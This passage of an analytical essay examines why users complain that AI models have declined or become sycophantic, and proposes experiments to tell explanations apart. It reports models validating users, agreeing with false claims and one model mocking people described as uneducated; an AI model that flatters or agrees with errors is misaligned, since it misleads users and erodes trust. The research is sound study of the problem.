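The least obvious behaviour is accepting the user's framing. For example, one person who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. A reply that offers tips accepts that the fear is a problem, though a reply could challenge this by calling the fear sensible. The fifth behaviour is telling people they did nothing wrong when a Reddit forum had decided they were in the wrong. On average, the models did this in 42% of such cases.

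A later version of ELEPHANT, described in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), still measures validation, indirectness and accepted framing. Its fourth measure is whether a model takes the user's side in a moral conflict whichever side the user is on. When Naveed and Fain ran this version without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini validated the user in 78% of replies and was indirect in 81%. Telling the model to be objective reduced these figures to 50% and 54%.

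The gap between models and people is large, but people who answer strangers online can be unusually blunt. One person in the ELEPHANT data told a woman worried about her boyfriend to "End it." In a letter to *Science* about a related study, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised questions about human baselines such as highly rated online comments (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026). *FIGS* (2026) criticises the measures themselves. ELEPHANT's validation score flags any reply that acknowledges the user's feelings, even if the reply then gives a correct and independent answer. Cold replies written to score as low as possible passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate test of whether they gave the user as much validation as the situation called for.

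ELEPHANT also can't test the status account, because it assumes that reassurance protects the user's face, while under the status account reassurance can damage it. An assistant that explained to a database administrator what a database is would offend her without raising any of the scores in the table.

### Does easy praise imply low ability?

There is good evidence that praise from people can have this effect. In experiments that began in the 1970s, the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and colleagues described two pupils who had solved the same easy problem. The teacher praised one and told the other that the answer was right. Adults tended to judge the praised pupil less able, apparently because they assumed the teacher had expected less of her. Vennemeyer and colleagues' formula for warranted praise has the same implication, since it depends on what one would expect from that person. An engineer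 who gets "Great job" for a simple sum can conclude that the assistant is exaggerating or that it expected her to fail.

People may not draw this conclusion when the praise comes from a computer. In *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra (2024) recalls that people in his 2006 study took a computer's praise at face value. That would make sense, because Meyer's adults had to believe that the teacher had formed an opinion of each pupil, and few people in 2006 would have believed that a program could do that. If a current assistant remembers that a user has run PostgreSQL for ten years and still congratulates her on creating a table, she has more reason to feel insulted.

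Too much explanation might offend people in a similar way. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argued that people apply the rules of human conversation to computers, including the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that a speaker should say neither too much nor too little. They expected a machine that breaks such a rule to seem inattentive, sarcastic or deliberately unpleasant, as a person would. They recommended letting users set the level of detail. But they based this on Grice's theory and on experiments about other kinds of politeness, and didn't test whether experts resent explanations meant for beginners.

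The nearest evidence on feeling patronised comes from *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023), which collected people's complaints about automated systems that behave socially. Some people disliked systems that talked to them like a parent or a child, or that pretended to be sincere when they obviously weren't. Inappropriate tone often made people uncomfortable, especially in marketing and professional services. These complaints resemble those of the ChatGPT users who felt "infantilized" when it told them to take a breath.

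However, they concern tone, and an expert can dislike a simple answer without feeling insulted. In the *Othello* experiment, the notes interrupted the experts' reading, which is annoying even if the notes don't seem condescending. The low-ability claim is therefore plausible for praise and a parental tone, but it adds little to the mismatch account when users complain only that an answer was too basic.

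### Is praise worth less if everyone gets it?

Praise can be accurate without raising a person's rank. If every child in a swimming class swims 25 metres and gets a certificate for it, the certificate is reliable evidence that its owner can swim, but it doesn't distinguish her from her classmates. The status account is therefore separate from the honesty account, in which praise is worthless because bad work gets it too. An assistant that praised only good drafts would satisfy someone who wanted information, but it might disappoint someone who wanted to hear that her draft was exceptional.

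Praise from a chatbot is also a poor way to raise anyone's standing. An assistant has no recognised rank and usually no audience, so Du and colleagues compare its flattery to a "private mirror". If a respected professor calls a student's proof elegant at a seminar, the other students may think more highly of her, but they are unlikely to do so because ChatGPT called it elegant in private.

Even so, people may enjoy such praise. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received praise they believed was sincere, some received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and the rest received generic feedback. Compared with those who got generic feedback, the people who got the empty praise felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated the interaction and the computer more favourably. They responded much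 like the people who received sincere praise.

This counts against the idea that people value only praise they have earned. But each group had only about 14 people, so empty praise could have been considerably less pleasant than sincere praise without the experiment showing it. The experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, roughly the gap between an average person and someone who outscores 84% of people. It also lasted only one session, and participants rated their own performance, not how they ranked against others. It therefore can't show how they would have felt after dozens of compliments in a week, or on learning that everyone else had received the same praise.

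*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the 1990s experiment that launched this line of research and found that people no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. Heyselaar suggests that people may treat a technology this way only while it is new. Chatbots are newer and talk much more like people, so the old results could apply to them better. If Heyselaar is right, though, compliments from chatbots may become less effective as people get used to the technology.

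Many people who complain about indiscriminate praise don't mention status. In the study by Noshin and colleagues, users found ChatGPT's feedback meaningless when it would validate any position, because they no longer knew which replies to believe. That complaint is about information, and it fits the honesty account at least as well as the status account. None of these studies told people that an assistant's praise was accurate but common and then measured whether they valued it less. Without that comparison, the claim about status is little more than a reasonable guess.

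### Does scorning flattery make people look discerning?

Research on ingratiation explains why someone might want to be seen rejecting flattery. In his 1964 book *Ingratiation*, the psychologist Edward Jones used the term for the tactics people use to make themselves liked for their own gain, such as complimenting others and agreeing with their opinions. He described a dilemma for flatterers: those with the most to gain from being liked are also the easiest to suspect. But their targets often fail to suspect them, because it is hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of you.

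Onlookers are less forgiving. In five experiments reported in *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998), people strongly disliked someone who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates, and considered them slimy. Pleasant behaviour towards a superior made people suspect an ulterior motive, and unpleasant behaviour towards a subordinate confirmed the suspicion. In a later study of 129 people, *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (Vonk, 1999), participants rated likeable behaviour less extremely when its target was a superior.

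The slime effect applies only partly to an assistant. The strong dislike in Vonk's experiments required a contrast between how someone treated the powerful and the weak, but most users see only their own conversations with an assistant. In the tests by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus came close to this pattern when it mocked people described as uneducated, but other users wouldn't have known. An assistant that flatters everyone should therefore seem insincere, but less slimy than a colleague who flatters the boss and bullies the interns.

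The person who accepts the flattery can also lose respect. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports 13 studies with 4,612 participants in total. Leaders who granted favours to flatterers often seemed naive, and observers thought them less competent and their organisation less fair. A ChatGPT user who posts a screenshot of an absurd compliment avoids this risk by showing onlookers that she sees through it too. Her criticism may even make her seem cleverer. *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005), a study that also reviews earlier work, reports that people judged a computer that criticised others smarter than one that praised them, and that people judge each other in the same way.

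But Rogers and colleagues studied leaders who rewarded a flatterer, not people who publicly complained about one. Anyone can complain about "Great question!", so if the complaint were only a way to show discernment, it would soon stop impressing people. The user who gave ChatGPT bad business logic to see whether it would object showed much better judgement than someone who repeats that chatbots are sycophantic.

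Users may also complain about an assistant in public, or make fun of it, to show that they don't depend on it. Reif, Larrick and Soll found in four experiments, published in 2025 as *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, that people judged colleagues who used AI at work to be less competent and less motivated. Users who complain may be trying to avoid that judgement, but the experiments didn't examine complaints, so this is speculation.

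### Are other people easier to flatter?

Some critics may scorn flattery because they think it works mainly on other people. Communication researchers call a similar belief about the media the third-person effect, after a 1983 paper by W. Phillips Davison. In one post quoted by Noshin and colleagues, the writer worried about others in this way, saying that "people" become isolated because ChatGPT keeps telling them they are right to distance themselves from their friends. But someone can worry about vulnerable people without feeling immune to flattery. There seems to be no published test of whether users think an AI assistant's flattery works better on others than on themselves.

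Experienced users would have little reason for such confidence. In an informal survey that Johnson and Gardner describe, most people expected experienced computer users to be less likely to treat computers as people. An experiment by the same group, with Janet Wiles, found the opposite. Experienced users felt better after a computer flattered them and rated its performance more highly, while inexperienced users didn't show this pattern. Reeves and Nass had also found that technology experts responded socially to computers, like everyone else they tested, and that people generally didn't believe they did this themselves.

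Those computers were very simple, but newer experiments with chatbots also suggest that few people are immune. The effects that Cheng and colleagues found in personal disputes barely changed when the researchers accounted for people's demographics and attitudes to AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested whether knowing about the problem helps. People sought advice on a conflict from a sycophantic AI, and some first saw a label saying that it was an AI, that it was sycophantic, or that its sycophancy could harm their relationships and wellbeing. The more explicit warnings made people trust the AI less and rate its advice lower, but didn't reduce its influence, so people can distrust a sycophantic AI and still come away more certain that they were right.

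People can also be too suspicious. *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion* (2007) describes four experiments on flattery in shops, in which customers reacted to a compliment more negatively than the situation warranted. Shoppers know the salesperson wants their money. Users who believe ChatGPT praises them to keep them subscribed may be equally suspicious, and may dismiss some praise they deserve.

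### Are experts defending their professions?

A translator has a reason to point out an assistant's bad translations, because her income depends on clients thinking they need her. She may also have spent twenty years learning a skill that clients now seem able to get from a subscription. Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl surveyed medical students and doctors in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and found that those who felt more threatened in their professional identity were more resistant to AI in medicine. But resisting the use of a system is different from believing that its answers are too simple or too flattering.

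An older experiment by Johnson and Gardner comes closer to showing that people devalue a machine's work. Sixty students rated texts and ranked items by their usefulness in a desert, and could change their answers after seeing a computer's suggestions. Some worked alone, some in a team of people, and some in a team that supposedly included the computer. Among students with a lot of computer experience, those teamed with the computer gave answers further from its suggestions and rated its information lower, at 4.6 on average, compared with 5.8 in the all-human team and 6.1 for those working alone.

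Johnson and Gardner compare this to a black sheep effect, in which a group judges its own disappointing members especially harshly. Something similar might happen when a company introduces an assistant as a new colleague. But the three groups included only 28 experienced students in total, and the effects appeared only after the researchers split the sample by experience. The students also weren't professionals and had no jobs at risk.

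This claim doesn't fit the complaints about dumbing down well. Experts who complain about simple answers usually want a more capable assistant, which would threaten them more. If they feared being replaced, they should be relieved when the assistant gets worse. Stella Laurenzo analysed thousands of Claude Code sessions because she wanted Claude Code to work as well as it had before. Professional threat better explains why some people say that an assistant could never do their job than why others are angry that it no longer does part of it.

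### When agreement feels respectful

Participants in Naveed and Fain's experiment found the objective assistant the least respectful. We would expect the opposite if flattery were generally an insult. Unless participants were reacting only to the assistant's tone, many people seem to take agreement itself as a sign of respect.

*Polite But Boring?* (2026) describes some people who saw a chatbot's challenge as an imposition. One thought it "strange" that the chatbot was questioning a decision not to vote, and another felt that it wasn't doing as asked. Others called its tone "snarky" or "rude". These people seem to have expected a chatbot to act as a subordinate. Their reaction was also about status, but they were offended by too little deference.

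A status account that explains anger at both flattery and disagreement could explain any complaint, so it is useful only if it predicts who will object to which. People who treat an assistant as a servant may resent disagreement, while people who treat it as a colleague may resent flattery. In Brown and Levinson's formula, only the first group would expect the assistant to act as if they had power over it. This is only a hypothesis, and the same person could treat the assistant as a colleague when debugging and as a servant when booking a train.

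The ratings also don't show that experts who feel patronised are imagining it, because the participants were discussing questions on which anyone can have an opinion, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. Someone may feel respected when an assistant agrees with her about the working week but insulted when it praises her for knowing what a database index is.

### Motives and truth

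Suppose an expert complains because she enjoys looking clever. Her motive matters if all anyone knows is that she complained. If half of an assistant's answers are bad, and she complains about 90% of the bad ones and 70% of the good ones, her complaint raises the chance that an answer is bad from 50% to only 56%, which makes it about as uninformative as indiscriminate praise. But if she says that floating point can't store 0.10 exactly, her motive doesn't matter, because anyone can check the claim.

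The people with the most to lose from AI assistants are often the best placed to notice problems with them. A therapist may worry about losing clients to chatbots, but she has also spent years learning when reassurance makes someone worse. If a company ignored every critic with something to lose, it would ignore much of the expertise it needs.

Asking people about their motives won't settle the question either. Participants in the survey by Hobbs and colleagues called chatbots "pandering" and "too pro-me", and one gave a reason that concerned harm rather than status, explaining that a chatbot that never questions a person's behaviour could lead to dangerous situations. A defender of the status account could reply that nobody admits to wanting status. But if both admitting the motive and denying it count as evidence for the account, no answer could count against it.

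The status explanation applies equally well to the people who dismiss complaints. Someone who tells a frustrated user that she just doesn't know how to write a prompt is claiming to be the more skilled of the two. An employee of an AI company may have a career to protect, as a translator does, and an enthusiast who has recommended the product to all his friends may not want to look naive. When Claude Code's heavy users were angry in spring 2026, the program really was deleting its own reasoning, even though some of them may well have enjoyed being angry and it would have been easy to put their anger down to wounded pride.

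## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

The five explanations predict different results when one thing changes and everything else stays the same. Counting complaints can't tell them apart, because all five predict that users will complain.

### What each account predicts

The table shows what each account predicts if it is the whole explanation for a complaint.

| Test | Capability | Rising standards | Mismatch | Honesty | Status |
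|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new versions compared blind | Complainers prefer the old one | No preference | Experts prefer whichever goes deeper | Complainers prefer whichever agrees less with mistakes | Complainers prefer whichever is less condescending |
| A frozen model judged over time | Verdicts stay the same | Verdicts get harsher | Harsher only from people who become more expert | Harsher as people catch it agreeing with mistakes | Harsher as people learn that everyone gets the same praise |
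| Experts against novices | Both get worse results from a faulty version | Experience of better assistants matters more than expertise | Experts reject simple answers that novices like | Both object once they know the facts | Experts object most if the assistant knows they are experts |
| Same answer, different tone | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference | Large difference |
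| Same tone, right or wrong answer | Large difference | Errors bother people more than they used to | Experts still reject correct answers that are too simple | Errors that agree with the user bother people most | Offence stays about the same |
| Public complaints against private choices | They match | They match, and complainers switch to a better assistant | They match, and experts choose more detail | They match once people know about the errors | People scorn flattery in public but choose it in private |

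Changing only the tone is the best test of the status account, because the other accounts predict that this would make little difference. Comparing old and new versions is less decisive, because if an update made the answers simpler, experts would prefer the old version under both the capability and mismatch accounts. To tell those two apart, researchers would also need novices' preferences.

Under the status account, people's private choices should depend on why they object to flattery. Those who scorn it to seem discerning may still choose it in private, but those who feel insulted by easy praise should avoid it there too.

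### Replaying complaints on old and new versions

Researchers could recruit 100 people who say a particular update made an assistant worse, and ask each for ten recent prompts, including some that went well. They would run every prompt several times on both versions, with the same files, memory and settings. The participants would then compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them, pick the better one, and say whether each was good enough. By the earlier calculation, a thousand prompts should be enough to detect a fall of about three percentage points.

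Researchers comparing an old version of an assistant with a new one need to collect fresh answers from the new version instead of reusing the ones people complained about. Suppose both versions succeed at 80% of tasks and fail at random. If people submitted only tasks the new version had failed, the old version would get 80% of them right, and the assistant would seem to have gotten much worse even though it hadn't changed.

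Some pairs should secretly contain two answers from the same version, to show how strongly people prefer one answer even when the assistant hasn't changed. Long conversations are harder to replay because the user's later messages respond to the original answers. The simplest solution is to replay a conversation up to a chosen point and compare only the next answer.

The replay should also go through the product people used, since requests sent directly to the model would have missed the Claude Code faults. It should also account for memory. OpenAI wrote in its account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

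*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) used a similar method to test users' complaint that OpenAI's newer models had less empathy than GPT-4o. The researchers sent identical scripted messages to three models in 14 emotional scenarios, such as grief and panic attacks, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies. Every model averaged between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10 for empathy. However, GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and slightly lower at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

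This doesn't show that users imagined the loss. The researchers used their own judge, which gave all three models such high marks for empathy that it may have missed a difference people could feel. Keeman and Keeman also tested GPT-5-mini, not the full GPT-5, and didn't ask anyone who had complained to rate the replies. The study does show why it's worth measuring several things, since users who say "it has lost its empathy" could be reacting to some other change.

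If complainers reject both versions equally, their standards may have risen, but the replay can't show that they would once have accepted these answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* proposes a more direct experiment, in which people use a stronger or weaker AI and then all rate the same saved answers. If people are assigned at random, harsher ratings from those who used the stronger AI must come from that experience. Including answers with known flaws would help show whether they notice more mistakes or just tolerate fewer.

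### Varying agreement, warmth and detail separately

Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked their objective assistant's disagreement or its manner, because the two changed together. Suppose the true ratings out of five were as follows.

| | Disagrees | Agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Warm | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Researchers who compared only a cold, disagreeing assistant with a warm, agreeing one would find a gap of 0.8 points. They might well attribute the gap to agreement, even though warmth accounts for 0.6 points of it.

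To tell the explanations apart, researchers could write 40 questions about databases, 20 containing a true claim by the user and 20 containing a false one. They would prepare eight answers to each question, one for each combination of agreeing or disagreeing, warm or neutral, and brief or detailed. Agreeing would be correct for only half of the questions, so researchers could distinguish agreement from correctness.

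Equal numbers of database administrators and beginners would each read one answer to each question. They would rate how useful, candid and condescending each answer was, then learn which claims were false and rate the answer again. If the honesty account is right, answers that agreed with false claims should lose much more in the second rating than answers that were brief or cold.

Other readers should first check that the warm answers are warmer but no more agreeable. The scale by Rehani and colleagues would help, because it scores agreement separately. Detailed answers will tend to be longer, so the researchers should include some answers that are long only because they explain the basics. Experts who want depth should dislike those even more than the brief ones.

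Experiments may need more than two levels of each feature to show where an effect levels off. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports an experiment with answers to personal and work conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Perceived sycophancy rose with the level, but perceived warmth did not keep rising after the critical answers.

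The features may also affect each other. When Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and tone together, agreement raised people's inclination to use the assistant again by about 0.76 points if its tone was machine-like, but by only about 0.22 if it was warm and human. Perhaps people suspect flattery when an assistant is both friendly and agreeable, as in Sun's experiment with compliments. But the interaction between agreement and tone was statistically significant for only two of six outcomes, and only barely, so another experiment should test it before anyone relies on it.

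### Who is the simple answer for?

A third experiment would give people the same simple answer and vary only whether they believe it was tailored to them. Participants first write several messages on a subject they know well, so that the assistant could plausibly have judged their level. Everyone then gets the same beginner's explanation. The researchers tell half the participants that everyone who asks this question gets this answer, and tell the other half that the assistant tailored it to them. The researchers then ask all the participants how useful and how insulting the answer was, and what level of knowledge it implied.

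The status account predicts more offence in the second group, because an answer fitted to the reader implies a low opinion of them. The capability account predicts no difference, since the quality of the answer is the same in both groups. The mismatch account also predicts that both groups will find the answer equally unhelpful.

*An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) used a similar design for online advertisements. According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 students saw the same ad for an invented restaurant with "sophisticated" American food. Those who thought the ad was based on their browsing history were more likely than the others to say that it implied they had sophisticated tastes, and more willing to buy a discount coupon. Students who thought it was based on their age and gender were no more willing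 to buy a coupon than those who got no explanation.

The assistant should therefore claim to have judged people by their messages, not by something general such as their age. The claim must also be believable. In another of the experiments, ads for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors. An administrator with ten years' experience may similarly dismiss "fitted to you" as a silly mistake, and her lack of offence would then be only weak evidence against the status account. The researchers should ask participants whether they believed the claim, and afterwards tell them all what was false.

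People may instead be annoyed because the assistant promised an answer "fitted to you" and didn't give them one. To check this, the researchers could give other participants an answer that is far too advanced, with the same two explanations. These participants should also be annoyed if the broken promise is the cause, but not if the cause is feeling insulted, since the answer overestimates them.

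A prediction of no difference also needs a stricter test than failing to find one, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Researchers should decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, say 0.4 points out of seven, and check that the whole plausible range for the difference falls within that limit. For example, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) varied an assistant's style and its use of personal context separately. It found that using personal context had no statistically significant effect on how much people liked the assistant, but it couldn't rule out an effect large enough to matter.

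### Complaining in public and choosing in private

In the last experiment, people bring their own work to an assistant that compliments it, and then give their opinion of the replies. The researchers randomly assign them either to post that opinion under their names for the other participants to read or to send it privately to the researchers. Everyone then privately chooses one of two unlabelled assistants, which give the same answers except that only one adds compliments, to use for a week of real work.

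If people scorn flattery partly to look discerning, their opinions of it should be harsher in public than in private. Their choice of assistant would then help measure how much of that scorn was for show. If the public critics choose the flattering assistant as often as everyone else does, their posts are weak evidence of what they want to use. Some participants should choose before they give an opinion, because someone who has just mocked compliments in public may feel she has to avoid the flattering assistant.

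The researchers should also show some participants a negative comment first. *Posting versus Lurking* (Schlosser, 2005) reports two experiments on product opinions. Reading someone else's negative opinion led people who posted their own to make theirs more negative, even after a good experience with the product. People who didn't post were less affected. Schlosser attributes this to posters' worry about seeming undiscriminating. If the same thing happens with assistants, a forum could become more hostile to flattery even if no one on it dislikes flattery more than before.

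But a gap between public and private opinions wouldn't prove that people wanted status, because they may be harsher in public to warn others.

### A worked example with invented results

Suppose that after an update in May, a group of database administrators says of an assistant, "It has become a yes-man and its answers are thin." The results below are invented.

In the replay, the administrators prefer the old version's answer in 62% of pairs. The new answers are 40% shorter but no less accurate. On questions the model answers correctly when asked neutrally, both versions agree with a user's false claim about a quarter of the time. The update has therefore made the answers less detailed, but it hasn't made the assistant more agreeable.

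In the experiment that varies the three features separately, adding detail raises the administrators' ratings by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale and lowers the beginners' by 0.3. This supports the mismatch account, since the same change suits one group and not the other. Warmth makes almost no difference. Answers that agree with false claims get high ratings at first, then lose 1.5 points when people learn which claims were false. The administrators evidently mind false agreement when they know about it, as the honesty account predicts.

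Administrators who believe the simple answer was tailored to them rate it 0.1 points more insulting than the others do, with a plausible range from −0.1 to 0.3. The researchers had decided that any difference under 0.4 was too small to matter. These administrators apparently find simple answers impractical rather than insulting.

The administrators rate flattering answers at 2.7 in public and 3.3 in private. In both groups, 70% choose the assistant without compliments. Having an audience makes their criticism harsher, but most of them prefer less flattery even in private.

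The administrators are right that the answers have become less detailed, and the capability account explains what changed. The mismatch account explains why beginners didn't complain. The administrators are also right that the assistant is too agreeable, but wrong that this is new. The honesty account explains why they mind. The status account explains only some of the harshness of public complaints. If the company reversed the update, the administrators would get their detail back, but the assistant would agree with their mistakes as often as before.

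The tests don't explain why they noticed the agreement only in May. The old version's longer answers may have agreed with a false claim but added enough qualifications to hide the agreement. Testing this would require another experiment.

### What can spoil the evidence?

Outsiders often can't run the replay because providers control the old versions. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Keeman and Keeman could still reach the model through the API, but the API doesn't reproduce the old ChatGPT with a user's memory and settings. Saving answers to a fixed set of prompts while the old version is still available would help anyone who expects a dispute.

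Outsiders can detect some changes to a model. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and some providers show these probabilities to developers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly request a single token and compare its average log probability over time. They could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to give two different tokens, because a tiny change to the model can change which one is more likely.

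*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to check whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. Auditors need a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison, so the test works for models with published weights but not for ChatGPT or Claude. None of these methods shows whether a change made the answers worse. Researchers could use them to decide when to look for a decline, but they would still have to judge the answers.

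Language models can judge thousands of answers cheaply, but Keeman and Keeman cite research showing that they can favour an answer because of its position, length or confident phrasing. In one study they cite, apologetic wording could change a judge's preferences about safety by up to 98%. A judge that favours long answers would confirm almost any complaint that an answer is too thin. To measure a judge's bias, researchers can swap the order of the answers and give it pairs that differ only in length. They should also compare its judgments with those of experts and beginners separately, since a judge that agrees with the average person may be wrong about both groups.

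When people copy each other's complaints, the complaints look like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose a complaint is 1.5 times as likely if an assistant has a certain fault as if it doesn't. Ten independent complaints would then multiply the odds of a fault by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. If nine of the ten people were repeating the first, the odds would be multiplied by only 1.5. Complaints posted before the first popular one are therefore especially useful, as are later ones that describe a new symptom.

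People also post only what seems worth posting. Dai and colleagues point to an OpenAI study in which only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional matters, although posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT had been rising. They also found that among requests for help on the ChatGPT forum, the share saying that ChatGPT wasn't working as expected rose from 17% in January 2023 to 32% in November 2025. This increase could be entirely due to people no longer asking how to use ChatGPT, rather than to decline or rising standards. The share asking how to use it or for guidance fell from 61% to 26% over the same period. If no post counts in both groups, complaints that it wasn't working made up about 44% of the remaining requests in 2023 and 43% in 2025.

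One campaign can also contain several complaints. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts about the removal of GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 6.3% expressed both attachment and dependence on it for practical work. Some users said that its replacement was less creative and less reliable, and others objected to losing the choice. A replay could test the claim about reliability, but comparing answers can't show whether people should have had a choice.

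One cause can also hide the effect of another. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the share of negative posts about Anthropic fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, while the share about OpenAI rose. Rising standards alone should have made posts about both companies more negative. Standards may still have risen for both while Anthropic's products improved faster, or different people may have started posting.

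Sometimes there is no good way to say what percentage of a complaint is due to the company and what percentage to the user's higher standards. In the threshold model from the Arena study, suppose an update lowers an answer's quality from 60 to 50 while a user's threshold rises from 45 to 55. She would have accepted the old answer with her new threshold (60 against 55), and the new answer with her old threshold (50 against 45). She rejects the new answer only because both changed. The company could still satisfy her by reversing the update.

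### What could providers release?

Providers could settle many disputes about whether an assistant changed by publishing a dated list of changes to the model, system prompt, reasoning settings, memory and routing. They could also label each answer with the combination that produced it. Users could then check whether a run of bad answers began with an update, and donate labelled conversations to researchers. If providers also gave researchers access to retired versions for a year or two, with the old system prompt and software, blind replays would be possible even when a complaint takes months to emerge.

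The most useful data would come from keeping a small, random group of users on the old version for a few weeks after an update. The provider could publish how often users of each version corrected the assistant, asked for another answer or abandoned a task, with separate figures for new and long-standing users. If these rates rose equally for both versions, the update probably wouldn't be the cause. Publishing these figures would raise fewer privacy problems than releasing logs, because they contain no conversations. They wouldn't include false agreement that users didn't notice, so the provider should also publish how often each version agrees with false claims in a fixed test.

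Providers could track users' standards by asking a random sample of users every month to rate the same saved prompts and answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* suggests that these fixed pairs would be a stricter reference than frozen models, which still receive new prompts. If ratings of the saved answers fell as fast as ratings of the current assistant, rising standards would be a good explanation for both declines.

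Providers should choose these measures before an update and publish the results even when they are bad, because a company that waits for a backlash can pick the most flattering figures.
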